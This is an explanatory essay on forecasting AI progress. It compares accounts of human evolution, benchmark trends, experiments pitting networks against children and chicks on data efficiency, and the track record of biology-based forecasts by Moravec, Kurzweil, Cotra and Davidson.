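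Brains have stayed about the same size over those 100,000 years, but their number has grown at least 800-fold since before farming, and total computing power has grown with it. Some of what Byrnes credits to independent learning came from adding brains, which is a kind of scaling. People also relied on experiments for much of the selecting that he credits to good judgement, and an AI would have to wait for its experiments too. He accepts that experiments matter but points out that some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements.

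The five accounts lead to different expectations:

| | What changed between ape and human | Expectation for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Better brains, with returns that stayed high | Very fast self-improvement, perhaps in a single project |
| Hanson | Groups began to accumulate knowledge | Many small insights, shared among competitors |
| Christiano | Selection began to favour a neglected trait | Steady gains, because developers seek usefulness throughout |
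| Pope | Learning outlived the learner | No leap of the same kind, possibly a milder one from AI research |
| Byrnes | People could generate, judge and build on ideas unaided | A change of pace when AI can do all three |

### One steady index and one steep test

AI progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI found one change in the trend, with progress about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The faster rate lasted, but there was no sudden jump in the score.

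Scores on a single test can jump within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. By 24 July the best score was 30 percent, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent. The foundation also ran Astra that day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, and the score rose by 37 points to 99.9 percent with no change to the model.

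Much of the steepness comes from using percentages, which can't show progress below zero or above 100. A model can get much closer to solving a puzzle and still score nothing. Small improvements in each step also look like a leap in the result when a task fails if any step fails. If such a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

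Statisticians often correct for this by using odds. A score of 0.5 percent means one success for every 199 failures, 30 percent means about one for every 2.3, and 62.7 percent means about 1.7 successes for every failure. The odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 rose about 86-fold from March to July, and about fourfold in the six weeks from July to September. They roughly tripled each month in both periods, which is extremely fast, but the apparent leap becomes nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Three readings from different models are too few to establish a trend, and the first was so low that a few extra successes would have changed it a lot.

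The index's straight line also depends on the choice of scale. Unlike a metre or a dollar, a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests. If a model's practical value doubled with every five points, a steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply that value by eight each year.

The steady index fits Christiano's and Pope's expectations for the period it covers. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expects a change that the methods available when he wrote had not yet produced. In the comments on his review, a reader cited Toby Ord's estimate that the compute a model needs rises with the twentieth power of its accuracy to argue for smooth progress. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Byrnes replied that learning on one's own is a separate way to improve that doesn't depend on scaling. Both could be right, since the amount of compute that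 scaling requires is little guide to when someone will find a method that needs less.

### From scores to effects

Human brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago. Brain size changed little after that, while people took up farming, built cities and learned to split the atom. A steady trend in a measure of AI capability could likewise hide the point at which AI's effects begin to grow quickly.

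Bottlenecks are one reason steady progress in AI could produce sudden gains. Thorstad notes that if only nine-tenths of a process speeds up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He uses this to argue against explosive growth, and it does limit growth as long as the slow tenth remains. But if AI could speed up 99 percent of the work, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. The last few tasks can therefore raise the limit more than all the earlier ones did, even if AI masters them at the same steady pace.

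A sudden gain in AI test scores might also have only gradual effects on the economy. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a new model, and a drug trial takes time however quickly a machine designs the drug.

Christiano therefore defined gradual change by its effect on the world economy. Change counts as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. Ngo points out that even this "continuous" future arrives much faster than anyone with a mainstream view expects. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* adds that it is hard to tell a real break in output from random noise, or even to know which quantity to watch. Output figures are also published with a delay, so they could settle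 the dispute only after much of the change had happened.

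## Controlled comparisons of how animals, children and networks learn

A more efficient way of learning could also change the pace of AI. Many people take the brain as proof that one exists, because children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Some forecasters conclude that current methods will stall when developers run out of text, while others expect researchers to find whatever the brain does better. Running out is a real possibility, since Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, only 20 times what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024.

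Both conclusions assume that the gap in data reflects a gap in learning ability. The gap in data could also come from what the data contain or from what a newborn already has. Developers also had little reason to use less text while it was easy to get. Several groups have tried to separate these explanations by giving a network roughly the same experience as an animal or a child.

### Counting words and counting sights

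Recordings of families suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 130,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) put the usual gap at three or four orders of magnitude, which fits older models such as GPT-3. But a language model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so a fair comparison would measure how much text a network needs to learn only what the child has learned.

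Children also see, hear and touch things. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. The text used to train the largest language models was about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has received about 50 times as much data.

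Gwern rejects this count in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive and predictable. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives a huge number of bytes but very little new information. He says estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If each image is worth 300 tokens and a child sees a completely new scene every waking second, four years would supply about 17 billion tokens. Llama 3 received almost 900 times as many.

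He also notes that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, although they may do worse on language tasks. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies most of what a mind needs, but weaker evidence against the importance of sensory experience in general, since blind people still hear and deaf people still see. Neither tally is conclusive, because nobody knows how much a learner gains from a second of sight compared with a sentence.

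### Language from 100 million words

In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited researchers to join the BabyLM Challenge by training language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and promised to put every model through the same tests. In the corpus for the 2025 round, about 29 million of the 100 million words are speech that involves children. Most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation.

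Models trained this way learn a good deal of grammar. The BLiMP test presents pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Networks therefore don't need trillions of words to learn the English grammar that BLiMP covers.

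The entries do less well at using language. On a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored below people, even after extra training that no child gets, on as many as 10,000 labelled examples per task. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Raha Askari and colleagues that tested whether small models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Models trained on 100 million words scored well below children.

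The organisers also wanted to test whether a model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. They dropped the test because the models had seen too little text for this ability to develop reliably. Earlier research had found that the circuits responsible form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the challenge allows about a billion words, even with ten passes through the same corpus. So far, networks can learn grammar from about as many words as a child receives, but not this ability. This is probably the most important gap for forecasting, because Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills quickly.

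Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models can learn robust rules of language from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. Many of the best entries learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a child has to follow a sentence from beginning to end. In July 2026, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reported entries from 18 teams. The top two systems read text in both directions, but the third reads only forwards, so the advantage of reading both ways can't be very large.

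Some researchers hope to find better ways to train language models by imitating how children learn. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), written by a participant in the challenge, says that results up to 2024 suggest some ideas from human language acquisition can help. In 2025 the most popular idea was again a curriculum, which gives a model easier material first, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

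No 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The retrained model averaged 63.0 on the language tests, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry in the competition. This may mean that the easy improvements have already been made, but only four teams entered the track, so it could also be due to the small number of entries that year.

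Adding images or a teacher model hasn't closed the gap either. One BabyLM track let entrants pair text with images, and another let a larger model act as a teacher. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), for example, a small model completes stories and learns from the scores that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives them. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the fourth round has no separate tracks for these approaches because few teams had entered, no image entry had beaten the baselines, and no entry with a teacher had beaten the best text-only models. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees, and a score for a story is much less informative than a parent's reply. The fourth round adds a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese, and ends with a workshop in late October 2026.

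The challenge gives networks and children similar numbers of words, but the computation they use still differs greatly. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a study of networks that reuse layers, notes that the rules limit words and repetitions but not FLOP. The retrained 2024 winner has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain would do that much computation in about 20 minutes, and more than 300,000 times as much in 12 years of childhood. A child may therefore need fewer words partly because the brain does far more computation on each one.

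### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one Australian child had worn on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 percent of his waking hours. The researchers extracted 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, most of them spoken by his parents. They trained the network to give similar internal codes to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to pairs that didn't.

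The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the same recordings. It chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing and about 67 percent for CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its score fell to about 35 percent on photographs of objects on a white background, which looked very different from the child's home.

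The experiment shows that simple association is enough to start connecting words with things, without any built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. This falls far short of what a two-year-old can do. The test covered only 22 categories, all fairly common in the recordings, while many children of that age know hundreds of words and combine them. People had also transcribed the speech, so the network didn't have to work out where words begin and end, which is one of the first problems a baby has to solve.

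### Chicks and networks in the same room

Experimenters can control a chick's experience much more strictly than a child's. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Newborn chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it as they would to their mother.

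In the second week, the familiar object appeared on one screen and a new one on the other. The chicks usually spent more time with the familiar object, even when it appeared from one of 11 angles they had never seen. Some of those angles changed its appearance more than swapping in the other object would have, so the chicks couldn't succeed just by matching images.

The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through it and recorded 10,000 images for each of the four versions of the first week. They trained several convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, only on these images, without labels. When shown the objects from new angles, the networks told them apart between 68.5 and 82.6 percent of the time, depending on the training method. Guessing would give 50 percent.

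Much of the networks' performance came from their structure. Before any training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1 percent and a 34-layer one scored 76.1 percent. Training with the most successful method raised the 10-layer network to 88.9 percent but improved the 34-layer network by only 4.2 points. Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. An animal's inherited brain structure could similarly greatly reduce the experience it needs.

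Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. Transformers lack this assumption and are reputed to need enormous amounts of data. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) repeated the experiment with transformers, using 80,000 images for each version of the chamber. Its main training method treated images less than a third of a second apart as views of the same scene. All of these transformers matched or beat the chicks, though the smallest did less well than the others. The transformers still scored about 7 points below a convolutional network trained the same way.

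By a rough count, the transformers and a one-week-old chick had a similar amount of visual practice. If an animal's visual system learns from a new image every tenth of a second and the animal sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in a week. The transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, a total of 8 million. However, the chick's images were far more varied in detail than the transformers' tiny 64-by-64-pixel ones.

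The networks had an important advantage over the chicks. To get answers from the trained networks, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 angles. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the tests. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single range of angles, the convolutional networks' scores dropped but stayed well above chance, and the transformers still did about as well as the chicks. The result therefore holds up, although the networks' highest scores overstate it.

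The three lines of research leave different things unequal:

| | Inherited structure | Active choice | Social teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | A child has an evolved brain, while the network starts with random weights | The network reads a fixed corpus | Children get replies, while most entries only read |
| One child's video | Same difference | The child chose where to look, and the network learned from his choices | The network gets the parents' words but can't answer or ask |
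| Chicks | Chicks imprint by instinct, and convolutional networks have built-in spatial structure | A chick explores, while the network gets images in a set order | None on either side |

In theory, active choice could matter a great deal, because a learner who picks the most informative example each time needs far fewer examples. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children don't seem to choose very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. Repetition may be more useful to a child than it looks, but nobody has shown that better choices explain why children need fewer examples than networks.

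When networks and brains learn from similar data, the gap between them nearly disappears for recognising objects and preferring grammatical sentences. It remains for conversation and for learning new skills quickly. None of these experiments supports the claim that networks are thousands of times worse than brains at every kind of learning.

### What did evolution supply?

Developers could accept that children need less data than language models and still deny that the brain learns any better. They could argue that evolution has already done most of the brain's training, whereas a language model starts with random weights. The model's trillions of tokens should then be compared with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection plus one childhood.

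In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take almost 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, evolution has to pass on short rules for wiring a brain, and the need to keep them short may favour rules that work in many situations.

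Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted much of this debate on his podcast in late 2025, concluded that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge but very little of the knowledge itself. If he is right, evolution was not pretraining in the developers' sense, and people do learn from less data than language models do.

Zador himself concluded instead that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring and that clever learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers assume. Spiders, for instance, hunt without being taught. In 2024 he and his colleagues compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, as a genome would have to, and rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. The rebuilt networks could come close to the originals' performance with no further training, so a short code can carry a lot of ability. The chick study provides another example, since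 a programmer can describe its 34-layer convolutional network in a page of code, and the network scored 76 percent before any training.

The genomic bottleneck means a genome can't store a large body of facts, but it could still give an animal a strong head start on learning. The right short code may be hard to find, because evolution may have used an enormous amount of computation searching for it.

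In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like anything familiar. The game worked exactly as before, but people's average time to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. A learning program did about equally well on both versions. Much of the human advantage at new games therefore comes from what players already know. The experiment can't separate the knowledge they inherited from what they had learned since birth.

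Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the practical way to reach a starting point that evolution reached by other means. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said developers are building ghosts, not animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have written on the internet. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, so most of that skill must be in place at birth. Gwern adds that some of it comes from the fetus practicing in the womb by twitching its muscles, and that a human baby, by contrast, can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours.

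Karpathy thinks pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general problem-solving ability, and that the knowledge may hurt performance by making the model more likely to recite. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core", which he guessed might eventually need only about a billion parameters. He doesn't see the amount of data used in pretraining as a serious problem, and he thinks AI can keep improving without copying animals. He expects the improvements to come from many separate fixes rather than one discovery.

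Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring), wants AI researchers to copy animals more closely. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no goal, so nothing that happens after training can show that their output was wrong. Sutton thinks that understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He expects language models to turn out to be a detour, overtaken by systems that learn continually from their own experience.

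Sutton's argument is persuasive about learning on the job, which ordinary language models do badly, but less persuasive about childhood. He plays down imitation, yet Henrich's evidence suggests that two-year-olds are much better than chimpanzees at learning from a demonstration. Reinforcement learning has also worked well on language models already trained on a great deal of text, so developers may not have to choose between imitation and experience.

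In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested a way to separate inheritance from learning. Animals have been evolving to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people's efficiency at these might be inherited. Mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. If people also learn those reliably from little data, they must have a better way of learning. Sutskever thinks they do, and he said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He also said progress now depends more on research into why than on scale.

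Sutskever said that learning to drive mixes the two kinds of skill. A teenager needs perhaps ten hours of practice, but Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Vision may therefore be largely inherited, which would leave the teenager little to learn. Emotions may be inherited too. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear. Emotions may work as a built-in estimate of how well things are going, which would let a person learn without waiting for the final result.

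The test with mathematics is good but imperfect, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages for their own use and kept the versions that others could learn. Generations of teachers have fitted these subjects to the human brain, so people may find them easy without being better learners in general. A fairer test would use a subject equally strange to people and networks and give both the same prior knowledge, which is very hard to arrange.

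### The brain's learning rule may not be the better one

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop modern neural networks, began to doubt the common assumption that if brains and networks learn differently, the brain's method must be better. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Neuroscientists have found no sign that the brain does this. Yet GPT-4 seemed to store hundreds of times more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes Hinton's conclusion that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

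The same essay notes that researchers have proposed brain-like learning rules since 1949, and that none has done better than backpropagation. But such rules can do well on easy problems. In the chick study, a network in which error signals could not pass between sections also learned to recognise the objects about as well as the chicks did.

Hinton compares how much knowledge brains and networks store per connection, which is separate from how much data they need to learn. Backpropagation stores a great deal of knowledge in few connections when text is plentiful. A brain has more connections than it could ever fill with facts, and little experience to learn from, so there was no selection pressure for it to store knowledge as compactly as GPT-4 does. If Hinton is right, forecasters can't assume that AI will stay below human level until someone discovers how the brain learns. Machines could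 surpass people with a different method and still need more data than people at every stage.

Gwern's catapulting hypothesis would explain both halves of this contrast without assuming anything special about the brain's wiring. It starts from an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on a set of arithmetic problems, it soon memorises the answers but still gets almost every new problem wrong. If they keep training it for much longer, it sometimes starts to solve new problems too, because it has found a general method that needs simpler settings than a list of answers does.

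He suggests that ordinary training leaves large language models in the equivalent of the memorising stage. He thinks brains avoid this stage because they have spare connections and keep changing them too much to retain details. This would explain why people forget most of their childhood but seldom make the bizarre mistakes that language models make. To get the same effect, developers would train a very large network on a small, varied set of texts, alternating between large and small changes to its weights. The large changes would catapult the network out of one solution and towards a better one.

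Nobody has tested this at the scale he has in mind, and he calls it speculative. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass through 100 million words would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of the amount used to train GPT-3. That much computation is feasible, but the model might need hundreds of passes, and storing that many parameters in memory would be a serious engineering problem.

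He proposes a cheaper trial with arithmetic, in which researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare how quickly different training methods reduce errors on them as the networks grow. His hypothesis would gain support if some method started out worse but improved faster, and would be in doubt if none did. If the hypothesis is right, a shortage of text would hardly slow AI down, and progress could come abruptly, because the new models would appear to fail standard tests until late in their training.

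### Do larger networks become more like brains?

If networks came to work more like brains as they grew, forecasters might be more confident in using the brain to predict AI progress. Researchers measure this similarity by showing the same pictures to a network and to a monkey with electrodes in its visual cortex. They fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units, then test how well it predicts responses to pictures that weren't used to fit it. They can also compare behaviour by checking whether the network confuses the same objects that people do.

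In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Abdülkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different kinds and sizes and compared them with the brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Larger networks trained on more data gave increasingly human-like answers, but their match with neurons in those areas rose at first and then levelled off, whatever the type of network or set of pictures.

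Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among networks others had built to do well on a standard image test, the most accurate had become poorer models of one of the brain's higher visual areas.

Even the behaviour of language models can diverge from that of people. People read a word more slowly when it surprises them, so a good model of a reader should give those words a low probability. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger language models predict reading times less well than smaller ones, because they are too good at predicting words that people find hard to guess. In the 2025 BabyLM round, how well a model fit reading times was also not strongly related to how much text it was trained on, although its grammar improved steadily with more text.

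Scores that compare language models with brain activity may measure the wrong thing. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined well-known results of this kind. Earlier researchers had often split sentences at random between the data used for fitting and the data used for scoring. Neighbouring sentences could then end up on both sides, and brain activity changes slowly enough that the activity recorded for one sentence helps predict the activity for the next. With these random splits, a simple signal that recorded only how close together in time the sentences came did better than the language models. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, sentence length and position in the passage explained the apparent success of untrained models.

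These criticisms don't show that every similarity is an illusion. In the chick study, networks that learned from the order of images in time succeeded and failed at many of the same angles as the chicks, which is harder to explain as a quirk of scoring. But even a perfect match in responses wouldn't show how much computation each learner used. Two programs can sort a list into the same order even if one takes a thousand times as many steps, and comparing the sorted lists wouldn't reveal the difference.

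In the brain-likeness studies, once a network's neural score has levelled off, training it with ten times as much compute leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't show how much training a brain-like system needs. It also can't show how much compute such a system needs to run, because networks of very different sizes level off at the same score. To apply the brain's FLOP/s to machines, a forecaster would have to compare how much computation each uses to reach the same ability, and estimates for the brain still span several orders of magnitude.

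## How forecasts based on biology have turned out

Anyone who uses the brain's computing power to estimate a date for AI is predicting both when hardware will reach some level and when AI will do what people can do. Either prediction can be right without the other. The hardware predictions are easier to check. Most of the AI predictions can't be judged yet because, as of October 2026, nobody has built a machine that matches people at everything or has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

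| Forecast | Hardware or growth | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Human level in about 2010, or between 2010 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest training run of 2025 uses about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Transformative model affordable by about 2050 |
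| Cotra, 2022 | Nearly ten times more computing per dollar in 2020 than she had assumed | Median of about 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Full automation by about 2040 |

Hardware reached the levels Moravec predicted ahead of schedule. Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, so $10 million bought roughly ten times what he had predicted. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that performed about 10¹³ FLOP/s. But no machine of 2010 had anything like human intelligence, so Moravec was wrong if he meant that AI would arrive with the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer. Christiano read him as meaning that AI would arrive while such power was becoming cheap. On that reading, the forecast has a few years left and looks much better, since deep learning advanced rapidly in that period on ordinary graphics cards.

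Ray Kurzweil did worse on hardware. In 2020 a $699 graphics card performed about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ordinary precision, about 300 times less than the 10¹⁶ he had expected. His AI forecast is holding up better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test. Winning it wouldn't confirm his figure for the brain, because the cheap hardware he expected to come first didn't arrive on time.

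Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate. She predicted 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, and xAI trained Grok 4, released that July, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The forecast's accuracy came from her assumptions about prices and spending and did not depend on her estimate of the brain's speed.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after her report, Cotra brought her own median date for transformative AI forward by ten years. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. None of the main reasons she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) was a new measurement of the brain.

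Most importantly, she now thought a model would only need to automate most of AI research. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including science. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, an AI that made them ten times faster by doing AI research would cut that to one year.

The lower bar also weakened her case for long horizons, which assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. An AI that writes and tests code for its developers does not need that ability at first. She therefore gave real weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough, trained with feedback after roughly every subjective second. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

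One discovery moved her forecast the other way. In her original scaling law, the data a network needs grows with its size to the power of 0.8. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for the best results from a given amount of compute, data should grow in proportion to size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that means 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many as under her original law.

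A commenter on Cotra's update thought it was backwards to count the DeepMind result as a delay, since the researchers had shown how to get more from the same compute, which should bring AI closer. It counted as a delay only because Cotra first sets the network's size by the brain's and then works out how much data a network of that size should have. Another commenter pointed out that an animal can't easily double its experience, since it would have to live twice as long. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than a network with plentiful data needs to be.

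### Davidson's model and its 2025 update

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's comparison between the compute developers can afford and the compute they need, but lets AI speed up its own development. He set the compute needed to automate every task at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, in line with Cotra's report, and the compute needed to automate a fifth of tasks at 10³² FLOP.

In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks as companies train larger systems, and people move to the tasks that remain. Once AI can do 6 percent of tasks, investors realise what it is worth and spend far more. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. With Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do a fifth of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as the model's median.

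Some of the program's behaviour comes from a coding choice unrelated to biology. The program calculates the requirement for every level of automation from the gap between the requirements for 20 and 100 percent, so widening that gap while holding the 20 percent requirement fixed lowers the requirements for levels below 20 percent. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps it at 10³² for a fifth of tasks, the requirement for 5 percent of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. AI then reaches the 6 percent mark, and the investment boom begins, about two and a half years sooner.

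In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with faster growth rates based on Epoch AI's data. He also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based the new figure on a guess that the AI models of late 2024, with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more compute.

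| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox also worked out a fast and a slow scenario, which ended in 2026 and 2035, and his average was 2030.

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Crox's work to review Cotra's forecast. He concludes that her largest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She and Davidson had assumed that it would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, a tripling. He thinks the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date.

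Crox's results only partly support this. Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved the date to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander implies. Lowering the compute requirement made a bigger difference, and the original requirement came from a report built on biology, so the biological part of the forecast may also have been badly wrong. The evidence for the growth correction is stronger. Researchers have roughly measured recent growth, but nobody has yet automated everything, so neither requirement, 10³² FLOP or 10³⁶, has been tested.

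### Two sets of growth rates

Alexander compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year with actual growth of 10.7-fold. Crox compares 2.5-fold with about 12-fold. Both use nearly the same figures for algorithms, so most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from their figures for physical compute.

Davidson's figure of 2.5 is the early growth rate in his model. The share of world output spent on chips rises by 19 percent a year, the share of chips that developers use for training rises by 55 percent, and output itself rises by 3 percent. Together these make physical compute grow about 1.9-fold a year. Better algorithms add roughly a quarter, and slow improvement in hardware accounts for the rest.

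Alexander gives a single growth figure of 3.6 for Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. Dividing by 1.3 for algorithms leaves about 2.8 for physical compute. The choice of years makes a large difference, because Cotra expected spending to rise sharply until 2025 and then double only every two years. Her rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.35-fold a year, very close to Davidson's. Alexander also gives 3.6 for the actual growth of physical compute alone, either by coincidence or by mistake.

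For the observed figure, he multiplies that 3.6 by a threefold gain from algorithms, which gives 10.7 before rounding. Crox takes Epoch AI's estimate that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and multiplies the lower end by three.

The choice affects how much of the gap comes from misjudging algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 12. It is the largest single error in both cases. Davidson also badly underestimated how quickly companies would buy chips and use them for training, and neither he nor Cotra allowed for longer training runs.

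### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra's main source, the AlexNet study, implied progress of 68 percent a year, which she adjusted down to 30 percent. This adjustment explains a little under a third of her error, again measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest came from the study itself. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

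The threefold figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI compared the published estimates in a 2026 essay and found central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Researchers often compare models with similar scores to see how much less compute the later ones used. This can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a 244-million-fold reduction in a year.

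Even a good measurement may mix several kinds of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) sets aside the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He estimates that all other improvements to networks and their training methods since 2018 have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year, the same rate Cotra assumed.

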